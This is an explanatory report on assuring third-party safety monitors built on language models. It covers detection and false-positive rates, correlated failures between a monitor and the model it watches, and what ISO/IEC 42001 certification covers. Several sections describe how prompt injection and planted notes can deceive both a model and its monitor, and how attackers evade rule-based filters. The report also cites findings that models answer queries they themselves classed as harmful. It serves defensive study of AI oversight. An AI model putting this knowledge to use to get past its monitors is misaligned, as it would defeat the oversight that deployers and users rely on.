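# Assuring Third-Party Safety Monitors That Are Themselves Language Models

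## What is a third-party safety monitor, and what does assuring one mean?

A safety monitor is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Companies that build products on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use monitors to catch requests for dangerous instructions, leaks of customer data and attempts to manipulate the model. A company can build its own monitor or use a third-party monitor, which is one supplied by another firm. Many are available. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers.

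Many of these monitors are language models, and they can misread a message just as the models they monitor can. A buyer, regulator or insurer therefore needs a reason beyond the vendor's word to rely on the monitor. Assurance is the work of providing that reason. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

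### One request on its way through

The security company Check Point sells a monitor called AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, which came from a firm whose acquisition it announced in September 2025 (Check Point, 2025). In one example from Check Point's *Screening Agent Conversations*, a customer of an invented shop, Acme Retail, asks the shop's assistant for the status of an order. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software ("tools") as well as write text. The shop is the deployer, meaning it runs the application. It has told the assistant to answer shipping questions and never to share customer records.

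The monitor can check a customer's message before the model reads it. The shop sends the message to Check Point, whose detectors look for a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model break its rules) or a prompt injection (text placed in material a model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction). Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* treats this check as optional. The check saves the cost of running the model on a message the shop would reject anyway, and it can keep sensitive data from reaching an outside model provider, but the customer waits longer.

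In the example, the customer's message is harmless, but the model then produces a tool call (a request for other software to do something) that is unrelated to the order. The call would send a customer's record, including bank account and social security numbers, to an outside email address. The monitor checks the call before the shop's software carries it out. One detector flags the call because it is dangerous and nothing in the customer's message or the shop's instructions warrants it. Another detects the bank account and social security numbers.

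If a tool does run, the monitor can screen the result before the model reads it, since a web page or database record may contain injected instructions. The monitor can also screen the tool descriptions the model reads, which can contain such instructions too. Check Point's main recommendation, though, is to screen the whole interaction after the model answers and before the answer reaches the customer. A deployer can also run old traffic through the monitor to look for attack patterns or tune the settings.

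All of this depends on how the shop has connected the monitor. Each request to the monitor screens only the latest exchange, since the shop is expected to have submitted earlier ones as they happened. The monitor does not screen the shop's own instructions, because Check Point treats them as trusted. Connectors also differ in what they send. Apache APISIX is gateway software that passes traffic between applications and models, and its plugin for Lakera does not send the contents of tool calls. According to Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, a reply that consists only of a tool call goes through unscanned. A shop that relied on that plugin alone would not have had the export checked, however good the detector was.

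The monitor also does not stop anything by itself. It returns a true-or-false flag, and the shop's application decides whether to block, warn or keep a record. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* describes a "Detect" mode in which the flag is always false, so a deployer can study the detections without interrupting anyone. A shop that forgot to turn this mode off after its trial period would get no protection, even though the monitor was working.

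### What a monitor is made of

The simplest monitor is a rule-based filter, such as a list of banned phrases or a pattern that matches tax numbers. In Check Point's *Custom Guardrails*, such pattern rules are deterministic and have no threshold to tune, and an engineer can work out in advance what they will catch. However, they miss paraphrases and can fire on harmless text, as when a user asks what a destructive database command does and the rule matches the command's name.

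Histories of the guard model, a language model or classifier trained to label content as safe or unsafe, usually start with Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that the moderation tools of the time enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish what a user asks from what a model answers. They further trained the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose model, on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for evaluation. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories in ordinary prose, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the model's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. The probability it gives to the first word serves as a score. Because the categories are part of the input, a deployer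 can replace them with its own.

Most successors are built the same way. *Opir* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, describes the current generation as dominated by guard models that reuse general-purpose ones. Those listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, include ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2; WildGuard, built on a Mistral model; and YuFeng-XGuard, built on Qwen 3. In October 2025, OpenAI released a variation, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the deployer's written policy at the moment of use and reasons about it before answering, whereas a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. This makes gpt-oss-safeguard more flexible, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that it is slow and costly to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

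A deployer can also prompt a generalist model to do the monitoring, without special training. In *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a feature from the data-platform company Cloudera, the deployer picks any model already configured in its workspace, and that model scores user messages, final answers, tool calls or tool results against weighted criteria. For user messages, the default weights are 40 for safety from prompt injection, 35 for safety from jailbreaks and 25 for relevance. The system blocks anything that scores below a threshold, by default between 70 and 75 out of 100. If the total is a plain weighted average, as the weights suggest, a message that scores 30 out of 100 on prompt injection and 100 on the other two criteria would total 72. It would pass at a threshold of 70 and fail at 75, so a buyer is relying partly on small settings like these.

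Real products combine these methods. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* states that the company's managed detectors use machine learning, language models and rule-based filters together, so a buyer often cannot tell which part produced a given verdict.

### Who sees what, and who pays

Six kinds of organisation take part, and none of them has a complete view.

| Party | What it can see | Who usually pays it |
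|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own model and training data; the traffic, if it hosts the model | The deployer |
| Monitor vendor | Its own monitor; for a hosted service, whatever traffic the deployer sends | The deployer |
| Deployer | Its whole application and the monitor's verdicts, but rarely the inside of a hosted monitor | Its own customers |
| Tester | The verdicts on its test items; the model itself, if anyone can download it | A vendor, a deployer or a research funder |
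| Certifier | The documents, staff and systems that its client opens to it | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| Accreditation body | The certifier's competence and working methods, not the monitor | The certifier |

One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops general-purpose models and also supplies a monitor. Vendors sometimes act as testers. Waibl and colleagues point to a public index of monitors published by a company that also sells them, and that company's products rank first in most categories. None of the three BELLS-O authors is a vendor.

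The organisations that give an assurer access to their systems are also its customers, and the UK government found that they may withhold information because of commercial confidentiality or fear of exposing their systems. An outside tester can buy ordinary access without asking permission, but then it gets little more than verdicts, and the version it tested may soon be replaced. Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* promises daily updates to the underlying models of the hosted version and updates at least every two weeks for customers who run the software themselves.

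### Testing, auditing, certification, accreditation

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, distinguishes four terms that people use loosely: testing, auditing, certification and accreditation. Testing follows a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing, such as the share of a thousand harmful messages that a monitor flags. Auditing gathers information about a thing and evaluates objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, system or person meets such requirements. Accreditation is a statement that an assessor, such as a certification body or laboratory, is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

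A third-party monitor may never have had a third-party assessment, because "third party" has two meanings here. The monitor's vendor is a third party to the deployer, but ISO/IEC use the term for an assessor that is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the monitor. A vendor that tests its own monitor, or hires a consultant to test it and controls the work, carries out a first-party assessment. A deployer that tries out a monitor before buying it carries out a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also class assessments by regulators acting for consumers as second-party, because those regulators represent the users' interest.

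ISO, the international standards body, writes standards but does not certify organisations or products against them. Separate certification bodies do, and they can operate without accreditation. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for certifiers that work to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system, so certifying the monitor itself would require a product certificate. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

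### Error rates and base rates

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that nobody can certify, in general, that a monitor makes no mistakes. If a model can produce any finite text, a monitor of its outputs can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for idealised policies about whether a text is true or what a program will do when it runs. A monitor that is itself a language model faces the same limit. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a monitor may still be very accurate in ordinary use. A monitor can also enforce some rules about actions exactly, provided it can intercept every action. For other policies, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerable error rate under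 a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

Two rates describe most of a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. They usually rise and fall together as the operator moves the threshold for flagging. Check Point offers four levels, from a lenient L1, which produces very few false positives, to a "paranoid" L4, the default, which misses very few harmful items.

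Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is right, because that also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, the detection rate is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%. A million messages then contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 950 and misses 50. They also contain 999,000 harmless ones, and 1% of those is 9,990 false alarms. Out of 10,940 alarms, 950 are right, or about 9%. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of correct alarms is

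bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%. Overall accuracy is not a useful summary, because this monitor gets 99.0% of messages right and a monitor that flags nothing gets 99.9%. False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, where one request may be checked several times. If a harmless request goes through five checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 5%.

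Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins. For language models, the base rate is uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, uses a figure of roughly 8% for malicious queries in real deployments. At that rate, 89% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct, instead of 9%. Particular kinds of risk can be much rarer. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users talk to it about suicide in a given week. The share of messages about suicide is probably lower than the share of users. A deployer that uses someone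 else's base rate can therefore misjudge the share of its alarms that are correct by a factor of ten.

Check Point reports that customers at production scale, after calibration, typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5%. At 0.5%, with detection still at 95%, about 16% of the alarms in the example would be correct. But Check Point doesn't give a detection rate with its figure, and a monitor that never flagged anything would also have a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Waibl and colleagues call monitors the "operational base" of every safety claim a deployer can make. If Acme Retail promises that its assistant will not leak customer records, that promise depends partly on a monitor that Acme did not build and usually cannot inspect. Evidence about the rest of the application will not show whether the monitor works.

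## Why can a monitor share the weaknesses of the model it watches?

A monitor matters most when the model it watches makes a mistake. If the monitor tends to fail on the same requests as the model, its detection rate over all traffic overstates the protection it gives. Correlated failure, as this tendency is called, can arise because the monitor reads suspect text the same way the model does, or because the two were trained on similar material.

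### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model receives the deployer's rules, the customer's message and the contents of a web page in a single stream of text, with no separate input for authoritative instructions. Training can make a model give more weight to the deployer's rules, but this learned habit can fail. Prompt injection works because of this. According to Lakera, models process all instructions as text and try to comply with whichever are most salient.

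A monitor that is a language model can also mistake the text it checks for instructions. Llama Guard's prompt, for example, includes the conversation as evidence, but nothing in the format prevents the monitor from treating part of it as a further instruction. Anyone who writes to Acme Retail's assistant is therefore also writing to its monitor. McCauley and Schulz (2025) showed in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single input can defeat both a model and the language model checking it.

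A rule-based filter doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can talk a pattern into ignoring a match.

### Shared training and shared suppliers

A monitor and the model it watches can also fail on the same inputs when nobody is attacking the monitor. If a deployer uses Llama Guard to monitor an assistant built on Llama, any gap in what the shared base model learned may appear in both. Models from different companies can share gaps too, because much of their training text comes from the same public internet.

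Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice exams. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for the other factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A buyer therefore can't infer that two models make independent errors because they come from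 different suppliers.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, they found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One likely reason is that a judge with the same false belief as the model will mark the model's mistake as correct. A monitor that shares a model's false belief could pass harmful medical advice in the same way.

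In forecasting, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model at about 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping training data as one cause. These higher figures don't show that different companies' models are more alike than copies of one model, because the second study correlated the gap between each forecast and the outcome. Both models' gaps contain the same outcome, so the correlation would be high even for unrelated forecasts.

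### The arithmetic of failing together

Safety engineers often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this picture to AI. For two layers, an exact formula gives how often both fail together.

Suppose a harmful request does damage only if the model complies with it and the monitor misses it. Let p be the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and q the share that the monitor misses, which is one minus its detection rate. Let r be the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The share of harmful requests on which both fail is

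pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

To see why, we can record each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Both layers fail exactly when the product of the two records is 1, so the joint failure rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here pq, plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

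If p and q are both 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%, so the joint rate is 1% plus r times 9%.

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the model's failures that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The monitor detects 90% of all harmful requests in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even in the case where the monitor adds nothing.

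A value of r that looks moderate can be the worst case. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, r can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If the model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 5%, r can be at most about 0.46, and at that value the model complies with every request the monitor misses. The formula also requires both layers to face the same inputs, and r can change when the inputs do, so it isn't a fixed property of two products.

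### What researchers have measured

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured r directly for pairs of monitors. Four generalist models and a rule-based filter with 174 text patterns each checked 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which were labelled "block". For pairs of generalist models, the median r was 0.34 if referring an action to a human counts as catching it, and 0.43 if it does not. In one pair, each monitor missed 10.5%, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. That corresponds to an r of about 0.43, close to the middle row of the table. The test did not include attacks adapted to the monitors.

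Some of this correlation arises because certain cases are hard for every monitor. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint failure, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available chat model, and attacked each one separately. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the harmful topics that got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. However, two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62. Controlling for how easily each topic could be drawn out of the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation, but only 34% on a model that refused more readily. Shared difficulty is as bad for a buyer as a shared design flaw, since the joint failure rate is the same either way, but changing suppliers won't remove it.

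The evidence on a monitor and the model it watches is less direct. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same 800 attack prompts through the undefended model and each safeguarded version. The guard model missed 14 prompts. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of all 800, so by chance it would have done so on about 10 of those 14. The published rates suggest it did so on about 11. These counts imply an r of about 0.02, so the guard model was not noticeably more likely to miss the prompts that the undefended model answered harmfully, though 14 misses are too few to be conclusive.

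A near-zero r on one set of prompts also does not show that a deployer is protected against a different attacker. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a second kind of attack, using about a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget, the success rate against the guarded model rose from 3% to 19%.

### Should a language model ever be the security control?

Lakera argues that a language-model monitor is open to prompt injection because every current language model is, and that an attacker will target both the monitor and the model it watches. A deceived monitor raises no alarm, and the logs look normal. To defend against prompt injection, Lakera therefore wants enforcement to come from a classifier that does not follow instructions and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Language models would sit on top of it and handle policies that need more interpretation.

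Lakera sells such a classifier, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its point about the shared channel is still sound, and McCauley and Schulz, who work for another AI security company, HiddenLayer, reach a similar view. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a classifier that misses a message will miss it every time. The managed detectors in Check Point's AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, include language models, so a buyer who wants the separation Lakera recommends would have to ask which component decides whether a message contains a prompt injection.

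A monitor can be open to the same kind of attack as the model it watches without failing on the same inputs. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this with BELLS, a benchmark that shares an author with BELLS-O. They asked models to classify queries as harmful or benign, and separately gave them the queries to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the queries it had classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A second copy of the same model, asked only to classify, would have flagged those queries. So even a monitor identical to the model it watches can add protection, perhaps because a classifier only has to judge the query, while an assistant also has to be helpful.

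We cannot calculate r from these percentages alone, because it also depends on how many harmful queries each model both classed as benign and answered. The tests date from early 2025 and used a fixed set of single messages. They show that a model can recognise requests it fails to refuse, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows that a second copy is checking and writes messages to get past both.

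Another reply is that dedicated detectors fail too. In BELLS, generalist models given a one-line question outscored all five dedicated systems, including Lakera's. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter that looks for improbable strings of text blocked every prompt from one kind of attack but none of the 100 fluent prompts from another. The guard model, itself a language model, provided nearly all the useful protection. But these tests mostly concern harmful requests, whereas Lakera's argument concerns prompt injection. A dedicated classifier could be worse at recognising harmful requests and still be harder to manipulate through prompt injection.

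Language models also differ in how easily planted instructions can sway them. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, had models approve or reject supplier payments while planted notes told them what to do. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments targeted by notes in the paying agent's explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored all the notes written for other models, and Gemini 4 Argon followed one. Under attacks tailored to it, Opus approved none of 640 frauds and wrongly refused 11 of 640 correct payments. The search for those attacks was small, with a main run that cost about $76, so a better-funded attacker might do better. Even so, the claim that every model can be injected leaves out large differences between products.

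Lakera's "never" is therefore too strong as a general rule. A language model can be a useful monitor against ordinary misuse, but it is a poor choice as the only barrier when outsiders can add text to its input and stand to gain from defeating it.

### Ways to lower the correlation

The most obvious remedy, a monitor with a different base model, has had disappointing results, even though it should remove the gaps that come from shared weights. In Yang's tests, monitors from different vendors were correlated about as strongly as monitors from the same vendor, and a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek reached 0.50 on the stricter count. Zanolini found that belonging to the same model family did not help predict which monitors would fail together under attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from software development that combining models reduces correlated failure, but with less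 than half the gain in reliability that independence would bring.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends remeasuring the correlation after every model update, which assumes the buyer knows when one has happened. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus and got another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a version field recorded with each call.

Giving the monitor different information worked better. Zanolini tested twelve monitors, made by pairing each of four small models with each of three records: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor read its record, the proposed payment and the agent's explanation of the payment. A forged invoice could fool the monitors that read it, but it never reached the others. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, any wrong approvals came from monitors that read the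 same record. Zanolini then required approval from at least two monitors that read different records. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both rules let through 0.1% of frauds.

The explanation was the only outside text that all twelve monitors read, and notes planted there caused several model families to refuse correct payments together. When Zanolini hid the explanation from the monitors, refusals fell to within five percentage points of their level without an attack. This remedy works for payments because the monitors can consult several independent records instead, but a chat message asking for dangerous instructions usually has no such records.

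Checks that do not interpret language remove the shared channel. In Yang's tests, the correlation between the rule-based filter and a generalist model was about zero. The filter missed 13.4% of the actions labelled for blocking and one of the models missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% were missed by both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also tested the filter and the remaining generalist model as a fourth layer for each possible set of three generalist models, counting referrals to a human as misses. Across the four sets, the filter caught 86 harmful actions that the three models had missed, while the fourth model caught 22.

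Even when the filter's failures correlate little with the models' failures, it can still miss many harmful actions. It missed 53% of the harmful actions involving cloud systems, which its rules were not written for. On command-line code from another research team, where every monitor missed most cases, its failures were only about halfway to independent of the models' failures. An attacker who knows the rules can also evade them. Yang tried an extra set of rules that cut the filter's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the sets of three models had missed. A buyer adding a monitor should therefore ask what it catches that the existing ones miss, because its detection rate alone doesn't show this.

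Zanolini's results show a similar trade-off. After one planted note, only two of the twelve monitors still approved correct payments, and both read the invoice. No approval rule could then accept those payments and still reject a fraud backed by a forged invoice. Adding a program that compared the payment's details with the vendor record solved the problem for every attack in the study. Notes could not influence that program, but a forged vendor record could still mislead it.

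The remaining option is to limit what the watched system may do. If Acme Retail's assistant can send email only to the address on the customer's order, the attempt to export a customer's bank details to an outside address fails even if both the model and the monitor have been deceived. This control fails when someone sets the permissions too broadly. That mistake has little to do with how persuasive a message is, so the control's failures should be nearly independent of the model's.

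Yang names three such designs. CaMeL runs restricted code and checks permissions before each tool call, FIDES tracks data from untrusted sources, and Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Yang found no measurement of how failures at one control relate to failures at another in any of the three, so the expectation that the controls fail independently still rests on reasoning about their design. The limits also make an assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that can write only to the address on the order can't send a gift receipt to anyone else.

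## What do ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports attest?

A buyer who asks a monitor vendor for evidence may well get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report before any test results. Outside auditors issue both documents, which concern how the vendor runs its business and don't have to include a detection rate. They can still be useful to a buyer who knows what the auditors examined.

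Suppose Acme Retail is considering a monitor called Harbour Screen. Its vendor, an invented company called Harbourgate, has 40 people working on AI and holds both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

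Under clause 4, Harbourgate defines and documents the scope of its management system. It has to consider its role (such as developer, provider or user of AI), the purpose of its products, and which customer and regulator requirements the management system will address. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for the management system.

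Clause 6 covers planning, in which Harbourgate decides which risks are acceptable, estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it could do, and chooses a treatment. A missed prompt injection that exposes a shopper's bank details would be an obvious risk to include. A designated manager then approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains. Harbourgate must also assess how its products could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse, and set objectives that are "measurable (if practicable)".

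Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and records. Clause 8 requires Harbourgate to carry out its plans, control planned changes and review the effects of unplanned ones. Harbourgate must also control outside products it depends on, such as a base model from another company. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. When something goes wrong, clause 10 requires Harbourgate to correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

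Annex A lists 38 reference controls, which are measures for managing risk. They include testing the AI system, logging its operation, recording where its data came from and planning how to tell users about incidents. Harbourgate doesn't have to adopt all of them. It decides which controls it needs to manage its own risks, checks them against the annex for omissions, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a vendor that buys a ready-made guard model might exclude some controls on training data because it doesn't train any models. Two vendors with the same certificate can therefore have different sets of controls.

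### Targets the vendor sets for itself

No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate, and none requires an outsider to attack the monitor. The control on testing requires a vendor to define and document its own tests and the criteria for using them. Guidance in Annex B suggests setting acceptable error rates and choosing test data that represent the intended use. A vendor must consider this guidance but can depart from it without explaining why in the statement of applicability. If a monitor fails the vendor's own criteria, the guidance suggests reconsidering the intended use or the performance requirements, or managing the deficiency, and the vendor can still sell the monitor.

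One target the guidance mentions is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate d with the precision p, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2pd / (p + d).

The monitor in the earlier base-rate example has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, about 99% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.97. On the example's traffic, only about 9% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score falls to 0.16. If Harbourgate set itself an F1 target of 0.9, the same monitor would pass on the balanced set and fail on the traffic. The guidance recommends testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, but Harbourgate chooses the test set.

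The guidance also gives only three examples of AI-specific security threats: tampering with training data, stealing a model, and reconstructing training data from a model. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a careful vendor would add jailbreaks and prompt injection to its own risk assessment.

### How the audit works

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certifying management systems of any kind. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added rules for certifying to ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces clauses from both.

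The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read Harbourgate's documents, settle the scope and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), training slides from an American accreditation body, stage 2 covers the client's internal audits, how it controls its operations and how it measures its performance against its own targets.

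The auditors interview staff, observe work and read records, but they don't have to test Harbour Screen with jailbreaks. At Harbourgate they might pick one recent update to the monitor and ask for the risk assessment, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release. They might then follow a customer's complaint about a missed attack through to the correction. They work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

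Under ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of the audit is to determine whether Harbourgate has achieved the objectives of its management system. If one objective is to detect 95% of the harmful messages in an in-house test set, the auditors should look for evidence that the monitor does so. A certificate can therefore lend some support to a vendor's figure, although the figure doesn't appear on it and the auditors need not rerun the test.

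When auditors find that the client has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that any major nonconformity has been corrected, but for a minor one it only has to accept a plan to correct it. The people who decide on certification must be different from those who did the audit.

The certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they must include complaints, changes and continuing control of operations. European Accreditation (2022), which represents Europe's accreditation bodies, says the rules do not allow certifiers to check only documents and records at the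 first surveillance audit.

With daily updates like Check Point's, a monitor can change hundreds of times between yearly audits. A certified client must promptly tell its certifier about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, managers and sites, and major changes to processes, but not a new version of the product.

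### Who the auditors are and how long they have

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out which auditors a certifier may send. Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection (including at least one year related to AI), and 24 hours of audit training. Each must also have recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's technical field, which for Harbourgate would be language processing. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after ISO/IEC 42006's year of publication (2025), three audits to the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, can count instead.

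These are sensible requirements for people who will judge risk assessments and change records. They do not include experience attacking language models, so an auditor might not notice that a vendor's in-house attack tests were too easy.

The length of the audit depends mainly on headcount. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. By those figures, a company with 26 to 45 people working on AI and responsibility for the full life cycle of its products would need 8.5 auditor days. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, also starts from staff numbers and then adjusts for the client's organisation and AI systems. If Harbourgate's auditors spent half of 8.5 eight-hour days on the 38 controls in Annex A, they would have about 54 minutes for each control. The 8.5 days also have to cover writing the report.

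A client may also withhold material it considers too sensitive to show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. The certifier must ask about such material before the audit, then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without seeing it. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

### Why the mark may not go on the product

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client may not put its certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that people might take as a sign of product conformity. The certifier's contract must also forbid the client from implying that the certifier has certified a product, service or process. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to give the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.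 Certifiers seeking accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006, according to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI.

Company announcements can blur this distinction. IBM announced a certificate for "the AI Management System (AIMS) of IBM Granite", its family of open models, then said the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models". Because the family includes a guard model, Granite Guardian, a hurried buyer could take the second statement to mean that a monitor had passed a test, but the certificate concerns how IBM manages its work on the models.

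Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells a monitor called Guardrails as part of its Bedrock service. In November 2024, AWS announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering Bedrock and three other AI services, and a year later it reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describes the certificate as independent validation that AWS is taking "proactive steps" to manage AI's risks and opportunities. A Guardrails customer would still need to check the certificate's scope. "No findings" means that the auditors found no fault with the management system, but it doesn't show how many attacks Guardrails misses.

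Regulators and insurers can misread a certificate too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. Certifiers must carry liability insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover, but ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that this is not product liability cover. If Harbour Screen missed an attack and Acme lost customer records, Acme's insurer should not expect the certifier's policy to cover the loss.

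### Reading Harbourgate's certificate

Acme reads Harbourgate's certificate in December 2026. The certificate is invented, but it has much the same layout as a real one, the *Certificate of Registration* (2025) that the audit firm A-LIGN issued to the software company Automation Anywhere.

| Line on the certificate | What Acme learns | What Acme still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Harbourgate Ltd, Bristol | Which company and site the certificate covers | Do the people who train the monitor work there? |
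| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Which standard the auditors applied | What error rates does Harbourgate accept? |
| Scope: development and provision of the Harbour Screen hosted service | The management system covers the hosted monitor | Does it cover the version that customers run on their own servers? |
| Statement of applicability, version 1.3, 4 May 2026 | A dated list of controls exists | Which controls did Harbourgate leave out, and why? |
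| Certified 15 June 2026, expires 14 June 2029 | The certificate is within its dates | What has changed since June? |
| Names of the certifier and the accreditation body | Who made the decision, and who oversees the certifier | How closely did the auditors look at testing? |
| Notice that products and services are not certified | The certificate is not a verdict on Harbour Screen | Does Harbour Screen work? |

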